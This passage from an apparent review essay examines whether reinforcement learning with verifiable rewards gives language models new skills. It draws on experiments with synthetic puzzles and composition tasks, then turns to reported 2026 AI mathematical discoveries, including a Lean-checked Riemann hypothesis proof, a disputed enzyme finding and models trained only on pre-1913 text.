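The researchers then used GRPO to train copies of this model, each on about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. On test problems with 2 to 10 operations, this training improved single-attempt accuracy but never pass@128. On longer problems, training on 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by as much as 42%. This gain extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, although neither stage of that copy's training had included any that long.

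Practice on problems with 7–10 or 17–20 operations taught the model much less, probably because in too many groups of rollouts, every rollout got the same reward. These results help explain why Yue and colleagues found no expansion at large k in mathematics and programming, which web text covers heavily.

Zhang and colleagues also compared RLVR with mid-training, in which the model learned to predict worked solutions to problems with 11 to 14 operations. They divided a fixed amount of computation between the two. Using most of it for mid-training gave the best single-attempt accuracy on these problems, while using most of it for RLVR worked better on problems with 15 to 20 operations. With more total computation, RLVR alone gave the highest pass@128 on these hardest problems. The model apparently learned efficiently from worked solutions to problems of the length they covered, and trial and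 error helped it solve longer ones.

### Old skills in a new setting

In another experiment, the pre-training text contained zoo problems of every length from 2 to 20 operations, but only two-operation school problems. The researchers varied the share of school problems and then applied RLVR, with half the practice problems set in schools. The model failed to transfer its skills to longer school problems when the simple ones made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training text. When they made up 1%, it succeeded even on school problems with 20 operations.

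One percent of this pre-training is 100 million tokens, so the exposure was small only in relative terms. The results also depended on more than the share. In a separate run, school problems again made up 0.1% of pre-training but came in every length, and RLVR then improved the model's results on them even when the model practised only on zoo problems.

This is good evidence that pre-training limits what RLVR can add, though the limit depends more on whether the pre-training data contained the parts of a solution, such as vocabulary, than on whether it contained complete solutions. The model pre-trained without school problems had to learn the vocabulary of a new setting from rewards alone. Web text covers schools and most other everyday settings, so a model trained on it would rarely face the same obstacle.

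### A puzzle language that no text contained

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave a model already trained on the web a task it could not have read about. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 online game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a string of coloured tape. One type of machine removes the colour at the front and routes the robot according to that colour, while another adds a colour to the end. Players' solutions existed only as images, so the researchers invented a text language for describing factories. They also wrote new puzzles. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept robots whose tape contains a particular sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

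In one test from the DELTA benchmark, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts each. After training on 742 puzzles, it solved all 100 in the test set.

The prompt explained the language and gave an example, so the model did not have to discover the rules. Designing such a factory also resembles designing a finite-state machine, a standard topic in computer science. But no text contained programs in this language, and the original model failed all 12,800 attempts, which suggests that its average success rate was below about 1 in 4,000. If knowing how to do something means usually succeeding at it, the model learned a skill it had lacked.

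Ordinary RLVR did not achieve this, because with no correct programs there was nothing to reward. Sun and colleagues therefore began by rewarding partial success, the share of test tapes that a program handled correctly. That reward stopped helping after about 100 steps, and the model still wrote almost no fully correct programs. They then switched to a pass/fail reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded, and then the success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%. They call this "grokking", a term for when a network suddenly generalises after long, apparently fruitless training.

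The model may have been learning slowly throughout the plateau, with no sudden insight at the end. Each training step used 48 problems with 16 rollouts each, or 768 rollouts. At a success rate of 0.1%, nearly half of all steps would contain no correct program, so progress would be very slow. But each success makes further successes more likely, and learning speeds up as they become common.

Partial credit was not always enough. On a harder family of puzzles, the model handled somewhat more of the test tapes but never wrote a fully correct program. Practice on other puzzles helped only if they were similar enough. Puzzles about matching colour patterns prepared the model well for finding a colour sequence, but equally difficult puzzles that treated the colours as binary digits did not prepare it well.

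### Problems that need another method

Sun and colleagues used a different task, writing programs that simulate balls bouncing inside polygons, to test how far new skills transfer. The model practised on basic versions of six types of problem, and its success rate jumped after about 200 training steps. It then solved 60–70% of problems that combined two types, such as a moving container and gravity, although it had practised the types only separately and had almost never solved such combinations before. It solved 50–75% of slightly harder problems but fewer than 10% of the hardest.

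The model still solved almost none of the problems with special starting conditions, such as a ball that bounces up and down forever without drifting sideways. The researchers conclude that the model could not invent a qualitatively different solution. I am not sure the test shows this, since a correct general simulator should also handle a ball that moves in a repeating pattern. The failure may come partly from errors in unusual cases.

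*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) tests more cleanly whether RLVR can give a model a method it lacks. The experiments used arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers wrap around after 10, with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of steps and asked for the result. For example, starting from 7, adding 3, adding 10 and multiplying by 4 gives 3. Other problems gave the result and asked for the starting number.

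The researchers fine-tuned three versions of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on worked solutions to short problems. One version saw only solutions that worked forward through the steps, one saw only solutions that worked backward, and one saw a mixture. All three then practised on problems with 6 to 9 steps. This is how often they solved such problems in a single attempt:

| Worked solutions | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
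|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The third version learned within about 40 steps to match the method to the problem, and it also became more accurate at using each method. The other two never learned the method they lacked. The forward-only model stayed at about 11% accuracy on problems that asked for the starting number, and the backward-only model stayed at about 12% on the other problems. Random guessing would score about 9%, since there are only 11 possible answers. The rewards both models earned on these problems were therefore apparently mostly for lucky guesses, which didn't help them learn a better method.

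### Combining skills that a model already has

A person who can reverse a word and can also delete its first letter can probably do one after the other. Language models often fail at such combinations. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues taught models two functions, f and g, but withheld the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) then taught the models to combine the functions, and this ability carried over to new settings.

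Krishnamurthy and colleagues got a different result with chains of small arithmetic problems, in which each answer feeds into the next. Some of their models had seen worked solutions to two-part chains, and others had seen only single problems. All the models then practised on chains with three to five parts. Those that had seen two-part chains improved substantially, but the others did not improve at all, even though they could solve the individual problems. The researchers acknowledge that this conflicts with the result of Yuan and colleagues and conclude that, in their own setting, RLVR does not teach composition from scratch.

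The length of the practice problems may explain much of the disagreement. The combination f(g(x)) has two parts, whereas Krishnamurthy and colleagues started RLVR on problems with at least three. Suppose a model can solve every part but correctly passes the answer from one part to the next only 5% of the time. It solves 5% of two-part problems, and about a third of groups of eight rollouts contain a success. For three parts, its success rate is 1 in 400, and only 2% of groups contain a success. For five parts, the rate is 1 in 160,000. The two-part worked solutions may have mattered because they raised the success rate enough for RLVR to start working. The two experiments also used different tasks, so this explanation needs a direct test.

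In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared practice on single functions with practice on combinations, using 24 of Yuan and colleagues' text-transforming functions. They started with a model fine-tuned on combinations of three functions, which solved 4.8% of unfamiliar combinations of four. Training it for 300 steps of RLVR on single functions raised this to 14.8%, while training it for 300 steps on combinations of three instead raised it to 42.6%.

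In another test, removing eight functions from the RLVR problems made the model worse at combinations involving those functions. Adding the functions back as separate exercises helped little with longer combinations, but adding back combinations that included them largely restored performance. When the worked solutions the model had trained on before RLVR left out four of the functions, it eventually solved 36% of unfamiliar three-function combinations, compared with 55% when they covered every function.

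### Practising the parts or the whole

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison using data structures, the ways programs organise information. A single-operation task might be to insert 4 at a certain position in the list 1, 2, 3. A composed task might require an insertion, a deletion and another insertion, with only the final list scored. One copy of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters was trained on single operations, and another was trained on composed tasks for the same number of steps.

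Training on single operations improved performance on those operations but did little for composed tasks, whereas training on composed tasks improved both. The difference was greatest for tasks in which the model had to carry out several branches of a calculation and then merge the results. Every version of the model could do the single operations almost perfectly, but the accuracy of the version trained only on these soon fell to nearly zero as the composed tasks grew longer.

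He and colleagues explain the difference with an upper bound on the probability of failing a composed task:

P(failure) ≤ C · ε

Here ε is the error rate on single operations as they appear in training. C is the largest ratio, across all situations, of how often a situation arises in a composed task to how often it arises in that training. In a task with ten steps, C is at least 10, and it equals 10 if the training matches the situations in the task perfectly. An error rate of 1% then limits the failure rate to at most 10%. If the task always includes a situation that makes up only 1 in 1,000 training examples, C is at least 1,000, and the same error rate puts no limit on the failure rate. Merging several branches may not occur in single-operation training at all, so even perfect accuracy there would not ensure success.

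### How more reliable steps can add a skill

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, report the opposite result, that practice on single steps can make longer problems solvable. If a solution requires M steps, and the success of each is independent of the others, then

P(solution) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_M

where p₁ is the probability of getting the first step right, and so on. With ten steps at 50% each, a model succeeds about once in 1,000 tries (0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024). At 95% each, it succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). A researcher who sampled 128 attempts would probably record the first model as unable to solve the problem. Practice can therefore produce a reliable new skill even though the model could already do every step some of the time.

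To test the idea, Wang and colleagues made up tasks based on four algebraic systems. In one, letters count upward from A = 0 and wrap around after Z, so combining ACZ with BBC gives BDB. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models for 100 steps on single operations only, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% had a success rate of at least 12.5% afterwards, and the average success rate on these was about 60%. Chance cannot explain the improvement, since a model with a true success rate of 12.5% would fail 128 times in a row less than once in 20 million cases.

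Accuracy on the separate steps also predicted success on whole problems fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. But Llama and Gemma models became noticeably worse at some operations they had already mastered.

Wang and colleagues' result probably differs from that of He and colleagues because the models had different weaknesses. Wang and colleagues' models earned almost no rewards at the start of training, so they were poor at single operations and had a lot to gain from practising them. The models in He and colleagues' branching tasks were already nearly perfect at single operations. If each operation succeeds 99% of the time, the formula predicts that a model will complete 30 of them correctly 74% of the time. A success rate near zero means that the model is failing at something else, such as remembering an earlier result or choosing what to do next. The formula can still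 apply if those count as steps, but practising isolated operations does not teach them.

### Longer problems and new structures

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) argue in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that many experiments confuse the ability to repeat a familiar procedure more times with the ability to combine familiar operations in a new structure. Zhang and colleagues' longer word problems, for example, may mostly require repetition.

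Researchers trained Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. The training puzzles had three or four numbers. With up to 32 attempts at each new puzzle, the models then solved 68–75% of those with five numbers and 41–45% of those with six.

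For the second ability, the researchers removed every puzzle using the pattern A/B + C from the RLVR training data, including four-number versions such as A/B + C + D. The original model could write expressions of this form but very rarely did so for puzzles that required them. After RLVR on other patterns, the smallest model learned to use the removed patterns correctly. This is evidence that the model did more than repeat what it had practiced, though it may have learned only when to use a structure it could already write.

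Some structures remained much harder than others. The smallest model's four-number expressions were correct 88% of the time when they divided one pair of numbers by another, but only 61% of the time when they divided a single number by a combination of the other three, such as A/(B − C/D). Park and colleagues suggest that the second kind is harder because the model has to commit to the division before working out the complicated part that follows. The number of steps therefore doesn't fully determine how hard a combination is to learn.

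### Three situations in which practice begins

Qu tries to reconcile such findings by measuring two things before RLVR. The first is the model's effective support for complete solutions. The second is how reliably it can carry out each primitive skill when somebody tells it which one to use. The two measurements give three main situations:

- **Amplification:** the model can do the steps and sometimes finds whole solutions. RLVR makes these solutions more frequent, mainly improving single-attempt accuracy.
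- **Composition-limited:** the model can do the steps but almost never puts them together. RLVR can add a skill if it finds some successes to reward. Otherwise, the model needs worked combinations, easier problems or partial credit.
- **Acquisition-limited:** the model lacks one or more of the steps. It probably needs more training text before RLVR can help.

Yue and colleagues' results on mathematics mostly fit the first category, as do Zhang and colleagues' problems with 2 to 10 operations. The model that had never seen a school problem was acquisition-limited. But the results on both sides of the dispute over composition fall into the second category, so the category alone does not predict whether RLVR will work.

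Qu's own experiment has the same difficulty. It used two operations on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, wrapping around after 9. Applying F and then G turns 52814 into 28145 and then 58145. Three small models learned from different sets of examples and then went through the same RLVR on sequences of two to four operations. The table gives their single-attempt success on new sequences before and after RLVR:

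| Examples before RLVR | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 sequences | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 sequences | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 sequences | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 sequences | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

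Before RLVR, all three models in the fourth row could do F and G almost perfectly, but none had solved any of the test sequences in 64 attempts. Only Gemma improved with RLVR. Its training records later showed that it could already solve 6 of 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 attempts before RLVR. If it solved each of them only once, that is about one success in 20,000 attempts. These rare successes, which had not appeared in the test results, were apparently enough to start the learning.

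The third row shows a weakness in measuring the skills separately. These models had seen G only inside sequences, and they almost always failed when asked to perform it alone. By that measure they lacked a necessary skill, yet they could sometimes use G in a complete solution, and RLVR helped them. Qu concedes that the experiment does not show that adding separate skill measurements to effective support improves predictions.

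Effective support is therefore the more useful half of the scheme, but a model's starting level does not determine what training can achieve. Sun and colleagues used partial credit to produce the first correct programs in their puzzle language, and Wang and colleagues made longer problems solvable by rewarding single steps. Neither group needed a worked solution to the full problem. Qu also does not yet have a principled way to choose the boundaries between the categories. A stronger test would classify real mathematics and programming problems before RLVR and check whether the classification predicts which ones the model learns to solve.

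## Discoveries that no training text contained

An AI that solves an open problem in mathematics probably did not copy the solution, because the problem would probably not be open if somebody had published one. Invented puzzle languages rule out copying in much the same way. AI systems solved many open problems during 2026, some of them famous. A proof checker can also settle whether a new solution is right. Discoveries in empirical science depend on somebody's observations, and it is much harder to tell whether a model made such a discovery or had already come across it.

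### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeta function, which for numbers s above 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, where it equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers occur. If the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below x is never wrong by much more than √x. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is about 38,000 too high, well within the square root of a trillion, which is a million. Computers had checked trillions of zeros without finding an exception, but only a proof could cover all of them.

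On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of who did what. Alpöge chose to combine two quite different ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting. He then guided the work to a similar situation for the real problem, after which, he says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

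The proof comes from a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on the related problem of limiting how many solutions an equation can have in a finite number system. He built a polynomial that has a root at every solution, with each root repeated m times. A polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, counting repeats, so there are at most D/m solutions. For example, if D = 1,000 and m = 10, there are at most 100 solutions.

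Derivatives show whether a root repeats, but whole numbers have no derivatives, so it was unclear what could replace the repeated roots for ordinary primes. The simplified setting suggested theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. A long chain of these lifts could stand in for the repeated roots, with each lift imitating one repetition. Claude suggested using √X lifts for a weighted count of the primes up to X, or 1,000 lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expects that suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians and says Claude made tens of comparable ones.

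Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone. An earlier attempt gives this some support. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis when asked, though it produced a new result about the zeros as a by-product.

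However, other things besides the amount of human help changed between August and November. Alpöge's timeline of the proof begins on 6 October, when OpenAI announced an AI result related to Stepanov's method, and Anthropic may also have had a stronger model by then. So some of what the proof builds on was probably published before Claude found the rest, although an AI had produced the published part too.

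### How a computer certified it

The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A checker confirms only that a proof establishes the statement somebody typed in, so people still have to make sure that the statement is the right one. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified the proof the next day on four grounds:

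- The statement of the hypothesis comes from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had vetted it long before.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is the one in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

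Two of these checkers come with their own formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists 175,187 modules, and one independent checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland also found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the discovery needed no new axiom of the kind Zahavy thinks models cannot reach.

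The certificate establishes that the hypothesis is true, but people do not yet understand the proof. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, notes that nobody has read all the code and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Understanding may come fairly soon, since a version about 220 times shorter, at 76,000 lines, appeared five days after the first. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports computer checks that confirm it.

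### Dozens of problems in six months

A single proof could be a lucky match between a problem and a method, so djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, looked at many open problems and ranked them by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months up to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than 32 from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for one year was four.

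Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how Alpöge found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. The conjecture is that if a polynomial map stretches or shrinks volume by the same nonzero factor near every point, another polynomial map can undo it. A map of this kind that sends two different points to the same place refutes the conjecture, and anyone can confirm that it does so by substituting the numbers. The result fits what some people suspected, that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can come from a broad search and are often easy to check.

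The counts do not suggest that AI results are, in general, more likely than human results to be counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results from the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that 78 of the 372 results OpenAI published on 6 October, or 21%, were counterexamples.

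OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. By the company's account, 63% of the 372 results are full solutions, and another 27% settle special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems. If knowing how to do something means usually succeeding, the model does not know how to solve open problems. But 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, which anyone can rely on however often the model failed on other problems. Mistakes are harder to notice without one. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

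A problem listed as open may also have a solution that the list's editors have missed. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 111 of them changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), some had been solved years earlier, and their status changed only because somebody had found or verified the old solution. A model that appears to solve such a problem may have read the answer. This is a serious worry for obscure problems but hardly one for the Riemann hypothesis, since any published proof would have made headlines.

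### What reinforcement learning contributed

It is tempting to credit these results to RLVR, because mathematics has better verifiers than any other subject. The evidence is clearest for an older system, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. AlphaProof learned to write Lean proofs in a loop modelled on AlphaZero's:

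1. The developers pre-trained a network with 3 billion parameters on code and mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on about 300,000 proof steps that people had written in Lean.
2. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical prose into Lean. It produced many versions of each, about 80 million statements in total.
3. For each statement, AlphaProof searched for a proof or a disproof. The network proposed steps and estimated how many remained, while Lean either carried out a step or rejected it.
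4. When Lean accepted a complete proof or disproof, the network trained on it, and the next searches used the improved network.

Rewarding disproofs made bad translations useful. If the translating model dropped a condition and turned a true statement into a false one, AlphaProof could still earn a reward by disproving it. Lean also responds to each step, so a long attempt yields much more information than a single pass or fail.

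For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated variants, such as special cases, and trained on those before solving the original. It used this method at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, after people had translated the problems into Lean by hand. It solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved, and took two to three days for each. The problems were new, so AlphaProof could not have learned their solutions from its training text, but the people who set them already had solutions.

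OpenAI and Anthropic have said much less about how they trained the models behind the 2026 results than about how they checked the proofs. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that a single agent with a single prompt produced almost all of the 372 results. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of them, along with compressed summaries of the model's attempts. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that OpenAI put the token cost of ten earlier results at about $2,000 in total and said that people had prepared the manuscripts with the same model. These disclosures don't cover what the models practised on or what they could do before reinforcement learning.

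RLVR very probably played a part, because OpenAI has said since 2024 that it uses large-scale reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models. But the models had also been trained on a large share of published mathematics, and they could work on each problem at length. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that they used an average of 1 to 20 million tokens per result. A verifier can also help without reinforcement learning, since a model can write a proof in Lean and use the error messages to revise it without any change to its parameters.

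A small gain in reliability at each step could explain a great deal, whatever its source, as in Wang and colleagues' algebra tasks. If the steps succeed independently, a model that gets 99% of them right completes a 1,000-step proof about once in 23,000 attempts, but a model that gets 99.9% right succeeds in more than one attempt in three. Only the companies can measure how much of such a gain came from RLVR, because only they have the models from before reinforcement learning.

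### Old tools and new ideas

The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised his own method in two of OpenAI's solutions. In a comment for Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes the method as a trick that had surprised him several times by how well it worked. It replaces a manifold, a space that may be curved, with a related object from ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of changing systems. Sauer had used the trick in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work in another paper. OpenAI's model applied the trick and both papers to two problems that Sauer thinks "could not be farther apart", and he calls the solutions deeply creative.

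The trick was already in the training text, and the model found where else it would work. Sauer's comment also suggests that reusing a known trick is a poor way to distinguish machines from people, since it opens with a common saying among mathematicians that each of them has only a few tricks and applies them again and again.

The August result on the zeros of the zeta function impressed James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford. He told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to supply one. Anthropic described the same work more modestly, as a way of extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas. Both descriptions can be right, because a new idea can consist of old parts that nobody had thought to connect.

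In May 2026 an AI disproved a conjecture that Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. Mullainathan told the journal *Nature*, whose report 张 summarises, that this was a genuine conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions instead of only searching through possibilities. But he added that it still combined ideas from the existing literature, and he does not regard this as a leap like Einstein's.

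Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that in March 2026, before the proof, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, expected such a problem to need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. In October, Tao predicted that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Zador, who is not a mathematician, writes that the proof seems to have needed no new kind of mathematics, and compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching further ahead than any person could. Alpöge's account fits Tao's second possibility at least as well as it fits this comparison, since it describes bringing theta lifts into an argument from a different area. Claude also proposed the right length for the chain, which is harder to reconcile with the Deep Blue comparison because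 it sounds more like judgement than exhaustive search.

Most of these verdicts are early. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that all 372 of OpenAI's papers contain clever new ideas, but also that mathematicians had yet to understand them. The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, part of OpenAI's October release, is one of the few that people have worked through. This hypothesis is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis and says that the zeros of the zeta function stay at least some fixed distance to the left of the line where the real part is 1. The mathematician Tim Santens had considered such a result "complete science fiction". According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), experts have now unpacked the proof, and one of them called its implications "staggering".

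The literature as a whole already implied these theorems, as a defender of the view that text limits knowledge could point out. But it also implied them in 2025, when neither people nor machines could find the proofs. As Finzi and colleagues argued, what a reasoner with limited time can get from a text depends on computation as well as on the text. Collins's concession about closed domains also covers these results.

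### An enzyme in a DNA database

No automated checker can determine whether an enzyme exists or what it does. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR after searching DNA databases for 21 hours. CRISPR is a bacterial defence against viruses that biologists use to edit genes. By early October nobody knew what the new system does, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

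The agents' finding drew on DNA databases as well as their training text. These databases record DNA sequences that biologists have measured in real organisms, and the search made these records part of the models' input. In terms of the data-processing inequality, the databases were another channel from the world to the model. The discovery therefore combines contingent facts that laboratories had already collected with a pattern that anyone with enough time could have found in them. What the system does inside a cell is a further contingent fact, and learning it will probably take a laboratory experiment.

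It is also unclear whether the finding was new to everyone. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them (New York Times, 2026, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

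If that is right, the conversations could not have reached the agents through training or through the biologists. The overlap could then be innocent, because two groups that search similar databases for similar things may well find the same enzymes. However, the agents' instructions might have pointed them toward a particular family of enzymes, and published papers might have contained hints. To establish that the discovery was the model's own, someone would have to examine the instructions, the agents' records and the training data. By contrast, people can verify a mathematical proof without knowing where it came from, and they have to ask only whether somebody had already published it.

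### Models trained on old text

One way around this difficulty is to train a model only on text from before a long-established discovery, then ask it to make that discovery. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed such a test in February 2026 at an AI summit in New Delhi. Researchers would train a model on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. 张 reports that Hassabis considers this a test for general AI.

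A model trained on text up to 1900 would have to discover much more than one trained on text up to the end of 1911. Einstein had the idea about an observer in free fall in 1907 and had published on it by then, so the later text could already contain the leap that Zahavy considers decisive. A model trained on that text would still have to work out the theory of curved space and choose it over rival theories of gravity. The unexplained drift of Mercury's orbit, already described in the literature, was some evidence for that choice.

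Researchers cannot simply tell a current model to forget everything after 1911. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that were told to answer as if they knew nothing after a certain date. With a basic instruction, GPT-4o succeeded on 65% of direct questions about later events. On questions that later events affected only indirectly, it chose the right answer 50% of the time. This fell to 25% when it reasoned step by step, perhaps because the reasoning brought up more of what it was supposed to ignore. Better prompts raised its accuracy on these indirect questions to 66%, still far too low for a test of discovery.

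Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch. Talkie-1930, one of the largest, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) lists Talkie-1930's sources as books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on about two and a half passes through 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913. GPT-1900 is smaller still, and is apparently the pre-1900 model that failed even when given Einstein's elevator thought experiment as a hint.

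### How the future gets in

Old books carry modern additions. Luo and colleagues had to remove library stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and notes by later editors. Another group's model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes wrote "Digitized by Google".

Converting scanned pages to text can also introduce modern facts. The best recognition software now uses language models, which can insert such facts where a page is hard to read, so Talkie's developers used older software that makes cruder mistakes. Even so, Talkie correctly named the American president of 1936.

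A model needs further training before it can hold a conversation, and the usual methods rely on examples or judgements from modern models. Luo and colleagues write that reinforcement learning from an AI's feedback inevitably brings in modern habits. They instead took answers from documents written before 1913, and a program rejected any answer containing a word missing from its source, apart from common words such as "the". Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and people checked them for knowledge from after 1913. A version of the 1913 model trained on those examples then wrote questions for about 288,000 more answers.

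To test for leaks, the researchers collected 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and measured how much each description surprised a model:

bits per byte = −log₂ p(description) / length of the description in bytes

where p is the probability that the model gives to the description and its year. Historical models found events after their cutoffs more surprising, while a modern Llama model was about equally surprised by events from every period. This suggests that the cutoffs mostly worked. It cannot rule out a leak about one particular discovery, however, and a single sentence about light quanta could spoil a test in physics without noticeably changing an average over thousands of events.

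### How much the failures show

Luo and colleagues also tested the models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions written for schoolchildren and unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. Most questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
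| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

The questions use modern language and sometimes assume modern knowledge, which puts the historical models at a disadvantage. Still, GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder questions. Its failure to invent quantum theory is therefore very weak evidence about whether a capable model could do so from the same text.

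Size is only part of the problem, since the modern model in the table, Xiaomi's smaller one, has fewer parameters than two of the historical models. It trained on 26 trillion tokens of text before any images, 100 times Talkie's total and almost 500 times the size of the 1913 collection. There is not enough digitised writing from before 1913 to close that gap, and using a modern model to reword old writing risks leaking modern knowledge into it.

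The content of the old text also matters. Nearly 98% of the 1913 collection comes from a single set of library books, and only 0.13% comes from the scientific papers of the Royal Society. All of it is in English, whereas Einstein and many of the physicists he built on published in German. The collection may therefore contain nothing about the conflict that Einstein was trying to resolve.

The historical models have also had little or none of the reinforcement learning that modern reasoning models get. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) would be less likely to leak modern knowledge than most other training done after pretraining, because a program can generate algebra or calculus problems and compute the answers without revealing anything about the twentieth century. If a historical model learned to reason well through RLVR and still could not get from the physics of 1911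 to general relativity, its failure would be much more informative. Even then, as Yakura and colleagues point out, no available modern model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff, so researchers would have to be careful about attributing the failure to the missing text.

### Predicting orbits without finding the law

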